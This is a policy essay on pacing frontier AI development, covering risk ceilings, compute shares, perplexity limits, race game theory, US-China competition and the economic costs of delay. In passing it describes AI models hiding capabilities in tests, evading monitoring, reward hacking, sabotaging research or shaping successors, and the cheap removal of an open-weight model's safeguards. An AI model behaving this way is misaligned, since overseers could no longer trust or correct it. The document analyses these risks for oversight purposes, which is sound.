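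Gan's regulator promises to keep the hazard below about 4.9 percent a month for the whole industry, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival might have caught up by then.

To see whether both promises are possible, Gan starts with the final model. Without any safety knowledge, its use alone would create a hazard of 2.82 a month. A hazard is a rate, so it can be greater than 1. At this rate, humanity would have about a 6 percent chance of surviving a month. The hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If the laboratory used every chip for safety research, each halving would take just over 2.9 months, and the full reduction would take at least 17.2 months.

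The laboratory has 30 months, the normal 18 plus the permitted 12, so it can meet the ceiling only if safety research is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity, the work would take more than 34 months, and no law, pause or reordering of research could enable the laboratory to meet the ceiling within 30.

Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for building the models. Gan therefore also works out a plan that a laboratory could follow. For the first 12 months, the laboratory stops capability research and uses all its chips for safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat its original development path with 12.5 percent of its chips instead of 50 percent. It uses the rest for safety research until the final model is ready. A laboratory that follows this plan can keep both promises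 if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe over the whole period, compared with 75 percent at full speed in Gan's main scenario. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years and would receive no services for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is this small only because much more powerful models, running on far more chips, provide most of the value afterwards. A company that served no customers for that long would also struggle to pay for its data centres, a cost that Gan does not count.

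The promises would involve much smaller losses if the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed. The laboratory would need only 7.5 months of full-time safety research at the start, and could then use 39 percent of its chips for customers while it resumed development. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the services they would have received over five years, but still about half of those in the first two years. The chance of catastrophe would again be 8 percent.

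The monthly ceiling limits the overall risk less than it seems to. A laboratory whose hazard stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is much lower under Gan's plan because the hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. A limit on the total hazard over the whole period would protect people more directly.

### Where Gan's numbers come from

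These results depend on judgments, not measurements. The main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development: the 18-month period, the 75 percent risk at full speed, the 40 percent risk under good regulation, the three companies, and the one year a rival would need to catch up. The group gave the two risk figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard it is to make safe.

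Gan then assumed that a 12-month pause at the start would produce the fall from 75 to 40 percent, and calculated how productive safety research would have to be. A month of research at the usual 5 percent share would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He therefore inferred the "assumed productivity" in his results from two guesses about risk. If the final model's hazard were a tenth as large and the ceiling stayed the same, the laboratory would need only about 2.5 halvings, or a little over seven months of full-time safety research. Gan's model is more useful for showing which facts matter than for predicting the risk.

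One of those facts is whether safety research works at all. If it achieves nothing, slowing down can make a catastrophe more likely, because people live with each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's scenario, limiting capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner see the same danger in standing still with a hazardous technology.

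The timing of a pause also matters, because three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. At the assumed productivity, a 12-month pause at the start that moved capability researchers' chips to safety would lower the risk from 75 to 15 percent. A pause that began in the last few weeks would do more harm than good, because the model already in use would be dangerous and there would be little later danger left to reduce.

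A later pause may be better because stronger models can help with safety research. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and that half of what researchers learn early on is useless for the final models. Under these assumptions, the best time to pause is month nine, which leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. The gain is small, and a government that aimed for month nine could easily misjudge the date.

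The chips for safety research have to come from current customers, capability research or both. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, finds that the better source depends on whether customers can immediately use the chips that capability research no longer needs when development ends. If they can, they lose a great deal when that moment is delayed, so it is better to take chips from current customers. If they cannot, capability research should contribute too. Even a moderate programme helps in this model. If customers gave up 11.5 percent of their services during the takeoff, mostly early on, the risk would fall from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger were smaller to begin with.

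### The AI Futures Project's four options

A real regulator would need a rule that inspectors could check. The AI Futures Project proposed four options, each harder to run than the last. It wrote them in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

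| Option | Example | What an inspector would have to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | That no chips train or improve models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its chips, and whether it publishes the safety work |
| Older models for AI research | Only models at least nine months old may help | Which model does each task, and whether the task is AI research |
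| Risk ceiling | 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

A pause is the simplest measure to check, but a company could prepare training data in advance and make rapid progress when the pause ended. Its staff could also keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. The AI Futures Project therefore treats a pause as a stopgap.

Minimum shares raise a harder problem, because much research improves both safety and capability, and a company knows much better than an inspector which it is doing. The group proposes making companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used computing power reserved for safety to build stronger models would then pay the full cost but share the benefits with its competitors. But a company that had to publish everything might avoid testing its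 most advanced methods, which most need safety research. The group suggests starting with a share of 5 percent and raising it if the system works. Inspectors would also have to make sure that companies did not train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, since either would turn customer services into capability research.

The rule about older models targets the point where AI speeds up its own development. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals. Inspectors would have to review an enormous number of tasks and decide which count as AI research.

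The AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best option if a government can run it well. The ceiling would allow fast progress when the evidence of safety was good, and would reward companies for choosing safer methods. The other options mostly add time early on, when models are less dangerous. But the ceiling depends on assessors' opinions. Companies would try to influence those opinions, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. The group cites a risk report by METR as an existing example of outside assessment, but notes that it lacks the numerical risk estimate a ceiling would require.

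Even the proposed 1 percent is very high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The AI Futures Project nonetheless thinks 1 percent a month might be extremely difficult to achieve during rapid AI progress.

Gan adds that no rule can set both the risk and the delay. A rule about computing power sets the dates but leaves the risk dependent on how well safety research goes, while a ceiling on risk leaves the delay dependent on that research. In his scenario, a ceiling that causes a 12-month delay at the assumed productivity would cause a 25-month delay if safety research were half as productive, and a 52-month delay if it were a quarter as productive. Governments would probably abandon a ceiling long before that.

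IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a conditional version of pacing. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. Only companies that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. This avoids slowing AI for a danger that may never appear. Inspectors would have to see how much of a company's research AI was doing and check where the chips and staff went.

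### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. According to Gan, Amodei argues that slowing the growth of capabilities could gain a year or two for work on making models pursue the goals their developers intend, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them. Amodei also believes that safety researchers can now achieve much more in the same time than they could a few years ago, because they have better models to work with.

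That belief is important to his case, because extra time is worth little if researchers cannot use it well, but nobody has measured the number behind it. Gan represents Amodei's idea as a pause in which the chips from capability research move to safety research. An inspector would have to confirm that capability research had stopped and that the work replacing it concerned safety. Counting chips would not confirm either, so the inspector would have to read the research. The same difficulty led the AI Futures Project to demand publication.

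### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI proposes limiting a property of the models. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested on 22 November that laboratories agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, built on this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want to limit how far it exceeds human ability and require proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

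Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower perplexity meaning better predictions. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of a word from huge amounts of writing and computer code. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, at about 0.99. If this is a natural logarithm, as is usual, the model typically gave the correct next fragment a probability of about 37 percent. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics when the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a probability of about 47 percent.

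The measure has the advantage of having fallen steadily for years, while models have outgrown one benchmark after another. It also reflects improvements in training methods that a limit on computing power would miss, as a METR employee noted in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By publishing its figures, OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its progress, which suggests that the proposal is more than public relations. The Rupture Brief also reports Altman and Brockman's statement that OpenAI hurt its competitive position by pausing the training and evaluation of its top models in September.

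Others doubt that the proposal would restrain anyone. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". The outline does not set the limits, which would change over time. Neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks.

An inspector would have to test each model after pretraining, using text it had never seen. Each laboratory currently tests on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at one company may not be comparable to 0.8 at another. A common test would need a text kept secret from every laboratory, and inspectors would have to look for undeclared models with a lower loss. They would also have to judge whether a company had reached its milestone for monitoring AI, which is more like assessing risk than taking a measurement.

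### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers and successful work.

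A limit on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, against 149 for o3. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5.

Companies could also cheat. Kaplan points out that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model remains just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would comply with the limit because it would be bad at predicting ordinary text.

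His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A model rewarded for results can learn to earn the rewards in ways its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of training exercises of this kind, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and then advance quickly when the limit rose.

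Pachocki had acknowledged part of this himself, listing progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal. He also listed the difficulty of comparing laboratories, the lack of a link to practical tests, and uncertainty about how low perplexity can go. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much a limit on perplexity would achieve alone.

The one rough estimate of how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. It found that the capabilities of open-weight models with the same perplexity rose about 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. A 20-point annual rise in capabilities, for example, would become a rise of about ten points. The real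 effect could be smaller, because companies would put more effort into methods the cap doesn't restrict. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' models at all.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These relate more directly to the danger, but inspectors would find them harder to observe. A company could train a model to do badly in capability tests, so inspectors would have to examine the model's training records and retrain it briefly to see whether hidden abilities appeared. To measure AI's effect on research, they would need to know what the company's staff could have achieved without it.

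For this reason Kaplan raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, and the AI Futures Project wants auditors with similar access. Larsen and colleagues would accept a perplexity limit as part of such a system, though they prefer other forms of pacing. Governments and companies could also arrange the access before they agree on any limit. The AI Futures Project suggests that they now choose auditors, decide what those auditors may see, and try out a safety share of 5 to 20 percent. This would cost far less than a pause and would begin to show how much a given amount of research improves safety.

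## What competition does to caution

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to one that does not, and a country may fear losing much more. How fast a rival goes depends partly on what it expects everyone else to do, but most proposals for pacing AI development treat competition as a fixed limit and allow only as much delay as a rival would need to catch up.

### Why companies race when they would rather not

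*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides its limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of finishing first and winning a large prize. Safety work delays its AGI but makes the AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe harms every company, whichever one caused it.

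In this model, more competitors make the race more dangerous even if the industry's total resources stay the same. A company without rivals can spend more on safety and still get the prize, only later. A company with nine rivals may lose the prize to any of them, and its own safety work does not make their AGI safer. Companies therefore move resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

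Above a certain number of competitors, the expected value of building AGI falls below zero, yet the companies keep racing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the company that builds it, a catastrophe would cost each company's owners the equivalent of $300 billion, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent. The expected value of building AGI is then $70 billion minus $90 billion, a loss of $20 billion, so the company would prefer that nobody built it.

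If a rival is going to build AGI anyway, though, a company that stays out still faces the expected loss of $90 billion. If it joins the race and has an even chance of winning, it can expect $35 billion in gains, which cuts its expected loss to $55 billion. So it joins, and its rival reasons the same way. Staying out would be better only if joining raised the chance of catastrophe above 40 percent.

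This may explain why some heads of AI companies warn of extinction while investing billions in AI. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the model's three creators work, adds that such companies can sincerely want regulation, because a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to cut corners. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different mathematical method and also finds conditions, which it calls the "suicide region", in which companies invest as fast as possible despite expecting to lose by it.

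Several policies could help, but some work only in certain markets. A limit on computing power always delays AGI. It also makes AGI safer if there are many competitors, but it can make AGI more dangerous if there are few, because companies with more resources would have used some of them for safety. Nobody knows how many competitors it takes for the effect to reverse, so a government could not be sure which result it would get.

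Mergers would reduce the pressure to hurry, but they would also leave banks and hospitals dependent on even fewer models. If a company could convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals would slow down too. A cautious public project could have the same effect, but because it would add another competitor, it would have to stay cautious even when it was losing.

The finding about the number of competitors depends on the model's assumptions. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that additional competitors make everyone less reckless. All the players in that model choose the same level of risky activity, and the most reckless player determines which levels can last. The danger in that model comes from having at least two competitors. The two models therefore give a government more reason to worry about whether a race exists than about whether it has five competitors or ten.

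### Two ways to describe a race between countries

People often describe the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the following scores to set out this view before criticising it. The American score comes first in each pair, and only the ranking of the scores matters.

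| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States scores 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and score 2, although both could have scored 3 by holding back. Inspections alone would not help, because each country would race even if it were certain that the other had stopped. Sanctions could help. If they took 1.5 points from any country that raced, racing against a country that held back would score only 2.5, less than the 3 from holding back, so each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did.

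*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human ability) is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Racing alone scores so badly here because winning is dangerous. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if this is true, a rival might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The winner might also lose control of a system stronger than its own army. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow democracy at home.

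Verification matters in a trust dilemma because each country's best choice depends on how confident it is that the other will hold back. With the scores in the table, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. But if falling under a rival's control scored −50 instead of 0, the United States would need to be about 86 percent sure that China would hold back. Inspections that raised its confidence from 60 to 90 percent would then change its decision, even without any penalty.

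Which description is right depends on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is. The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* derives the dividing line. Suppose winning is worth *W*, a catastrophe would do harm *D*, and *p* is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. Racing against a country that holds back is a bad bet if:

p > W / (W + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country should prefer mutual restraint once it puts the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent. If the two are equal in size, the threshold is 50 percent. Restraint can last only if each government's estimate of the risk is above its own threshold. If American leaders put the risk at 20 percent and Chinese leaders at 1 percent, China might still want to race after verifying that the United States had stopped.

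### The case for racing and the replies

The best arguments for racing accept that AI is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind permanently. Each would therefore be tempted to break a treaty on AI and to suspect the others of breaking it. The commentator Hunter Ash adds that nuclear deterrence is no model for such a treaty, because a country with nuclear weapons can respond to an attack, while a country without AGI may have no way to respond to a rival that has it.

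Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how a government concerned only with national survival could decide to race. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, while holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build it. If the United States considers Chinese control as bad as no control, it would build. The winner could also set the terms for everyone else, and many Americans would rather a democracy did so. A country with a comfortable lead might even give up some of it to work on safety, which it could not do if it were behind.

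Speed might bring safety benefits beyond giving researchers stronger models to work with. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period may be the one before AGI, when governments are unsure what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race would shorten that period.

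The obvious weakness in the case for racing is that China's decision is not fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an American race would make a Chinese one more likely, because China would fear the result and conclude that restraint was impossible. They cite research from 2025 that found no sign in Chinese rhetoric or investment of a race to AGI. They also lower two scores in the prisoner's dilemma, to 3 for racing alone and 1 for a mutual race. But racing alone then scores the same as mutual restraint, so a country with any doubt about its rival's restraint would still race. Their argument therefore depends on the further benefits they expect from cooperation, such as joint safety research, to make mutual restraint score higher than racing alone.

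It is also unclear whether the leader would set the terms. A country might need a very large lead to dominate others, and rivals could shrink that lead by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would allow a country to reliably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, because the attacker could not test its plan beforehand and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons. A RAND report describes a similar economic view, in which rivals erode an early advantage by investing and imitating. The leader could still pull far ahead if AI rapidly improved itself, but this would also make the leader more likely to lose control of the AI.

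Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would divert money from safety and make it harder for the two countries to work on it together. Officials who feared defeat might accept a more than 10 percent risk of losing control.

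These replies show that a race is worse than mutual restraint, but a country still needs a way to get its rival to hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's example, an agreement would have to bring the 20 percent chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, and experts disagree about whether inspectors could provide that much confidence. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine both countries' military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe's view fits the present industry better, since the companies with the strongest models also sell AI to the public.

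Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading countries and companies agree on standards, such as special hardware, that make military AI recognisable. These standards would make some later agreements easier to check but would not limit a civilian laboratory building superintelligence. *Strategic Preemption* warns that inspections could slow a race early on but still leave it unstable in its final stage, when one side might be able to break out and win.

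Countries can also use threats to make a rival stop. Under a proposal called mutually assured AI malfunction, they would sabotage or even bomb any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but a mistaken attack could start a nuclear war. Eventually, better chips and training methods would also let a country build powerful AI without the huge data centres that make a project easy to find.

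### How far ahead the United States is

American policymakers often assumed that Chinese models were about six months behind. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on China concluded that this is no longer true in some areas critical to national security, particularly cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). According to the report, an American developer found in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete tools for cyberattacks on its own. It did this about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

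General tests also suggest a small gap between public American and Chinese models. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (周, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the open-weight Kimi K3, released in July, fourth among 189 models. These comparisons probably understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models that they have not released. But Gan's plan for a 12-month delay assumed a rival would need a year to catch up, and a five-month lead would leave much less room for caution.

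How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on how China has kept up. The House chairmen attribute much of China's apparent progress to copying. They say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce the models' abilities. If copying is the main reason China has kept up, slower American progress would also slow China, and the United States could be more careful without losing its whole lead. If Chinese companies can make the same advances themselves, the United States would lose more by pausing.

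### Chinese models that anyone can download

Open-weight models make any one country's limits less effective. A US rule that keeps a dangerous model off the market protects people only until a developer elsewhere publishes a similar one. The House chairmen say users can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cite public reports that in late September and early October an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool, powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to breach several of South Korea's largest banks within days.

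American companies use Chinese models for ordinary work too. The chairmen examined the rental company Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Airbnb adapted Alibaba's Qwen models for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. According to the House report, Airbnb runs the models on American infrastructure and has neither paid a Chinese developer nor kept a commercial agreement with one (Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says*, 2026).

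The chairmen compare this to the spread of telephone network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. AI models could be harder to trace, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. The chairmen also worry that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, and that Beijing is deliberately making other countries dependent on them.

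The comparison with Huawei has limits. Airbnb has its own copy of the model, so Alibaba cannot switch it off or raise its price. Airbnb would become dependent later if it needed newer versions and China restricted them or charged more. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

The chairmen want the United States to build its own competitive open-weight models. That would make companies less dependent on China but would not keep powerful models away from attackers, who could download the American ones too. Any limit on the most dangerous open-weight models would need to cover developers in both countries.

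### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel could be useful even without inspections. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, for example, officials could explain what had happened before China treated it as an attack. But neither country has to slow its AI development to use the channel.

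The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026), but he gave no details. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

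China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. *Xi meets Trump* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, says that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, not a joint commitment. Without a more detailed text, neither government could easily accuse the other of breaking an agreement.

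Other events that week showed that the two governments were still far apart. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that at the summit Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The talks also left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

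### The warning in *Qiushi*

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually strong warning about AI. 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that if AI capabilities grew explosively, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning on 27 November in 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

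Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Its tone also differs from China's in September, when China dismissed American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). If Chinese leaders now consider loss of control a serious possibility, the race is more likely to be a trust dilemma for them too.

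The essay is weak evidence of a change in policy, though. Some readers take it as the journal's own view, and it does not call for slower development. It blames unilateral export controls and exclusive groups of countries for the lack of trust that hinders cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. China could use its warning to press for weaker controls on chips. Zhipu, meanwhile, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

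## What rules cost in lost innovation

If a rule slowed every developer equally, none would fall behind the others, but the public would still wait longer for AI's benefits. How much the public would lose by waiting depends on how much AI contributes and how much of that contribution the rule would delay. So far, most of the measured contribution to growth comes from building AI, and economists disagree about how much more will come from using it.

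### What AI adds to the economy so far

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, adds up American spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers. This spending contributed meaningfully to economic growth from 2025 to early 2026. But GDP counts only what a country produces itself, and the United States imports much of the equipment. In the third quarter of 2026, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). That comparison does not separately count the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs people in the United States.

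If AI were making the whole workforce more productive, output per hour should be speeding up most in the industries best suited to using it. Soto and colleagues found that productivity does grow faster in these industries, but the pattern has been fairly stable over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the recent rise in American productivity growth to causes older than generative AI. It also found that demand from data centres had pushed up the price of memory chips and other goods enough to raise inflation.

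Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Differences in AI adoption explain only about 3 percent of the variation in how much each industry's contribution to productivity growth has changed since the 2010s (Kansas City Fed, 2026). Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but it did find gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity at the economy-wide level’*).

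One explanation is that most companies have barely started using AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, mostly through bought subscriptions. A later summary, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, reports that the executives also believed AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains show.

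### Why faster coding has produced less extra software

Programmers adopted AI early, and researchers can count what they produce at each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers who adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180 percent more changes to their code, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish software themselves.

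People still have to review, test and launch the code AI writes. Suppose that writing code takes half the time needed to produce a program, and AI makes that step ten times faster. The whole job then takes 55 percent as long as before, so a team can produce about 80 percent more programs, not ten times as many.

Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps have launched on four large marketplaces since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The apps may be poor, or users may need longer to discover them.

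Developers choose when to adopt AI, and they may do so just as they get busier. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They could not measure software quality directly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

### Benefits that productivity figures miss

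Some of AI's benefits hardly appear in GDP. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In results published in 2025, radiologists with AI support found 29 percent more cancers and had 44 percent less reading to do. This is much stronger evidence of medical benefit than a model's score on a medical exam, although finding more cancers does not prove that more women survive.

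The Swedish system is a specialised program for reading X-rays, so a rule for frontier developers would not have delayed it, though a rule for all medical AI might have. Scientific research depends more on the strongest general models. Carollo and colleagues cite the use of AI to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. Delaying a frontier model could therefore delay discoveries whose value nobody can estimate in advance.

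### What forecasts imply about delay

Forecasts of productivity gains from AI vary widely. According to the Canadian bank BMO, the US Congressional Budget Office assumes that generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which would make output 1 percent higher by 2036. Anthropic's researchers estimated in November 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour, then lowered their estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in early 2026. BMO points out that Anthropic has an interest in optimistic forecasts.

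The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. If a rule delayed all of the forecast gains from AI by a year, output would be about $30 billion a year lower under the Budget Office's forecast, and $300 billion to $360 billion lower under Anthropic's revised one. A rule that delayed only new frontier models would cost less, because companies could keep learning to use the models they already have.

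Delay would cost far more if AI could replace most human labour. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by growth of more than 30 percent a year by the end of the century. At 30 percent growth, a one-year delay would leave an economy 23 percent smaller than it could have been. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation could prevent such growth, but probably only if countries coordinated worldwide for a long time. AI this capable would also pose the greatest danger of a loss of control, so the reason to consider delay would be strongest in the same scenario.

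### What happened to apps under the GDPR

Much of the evidence that regulation reduces digital innovation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Since May 2018, it has restricted how companies use personal data, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

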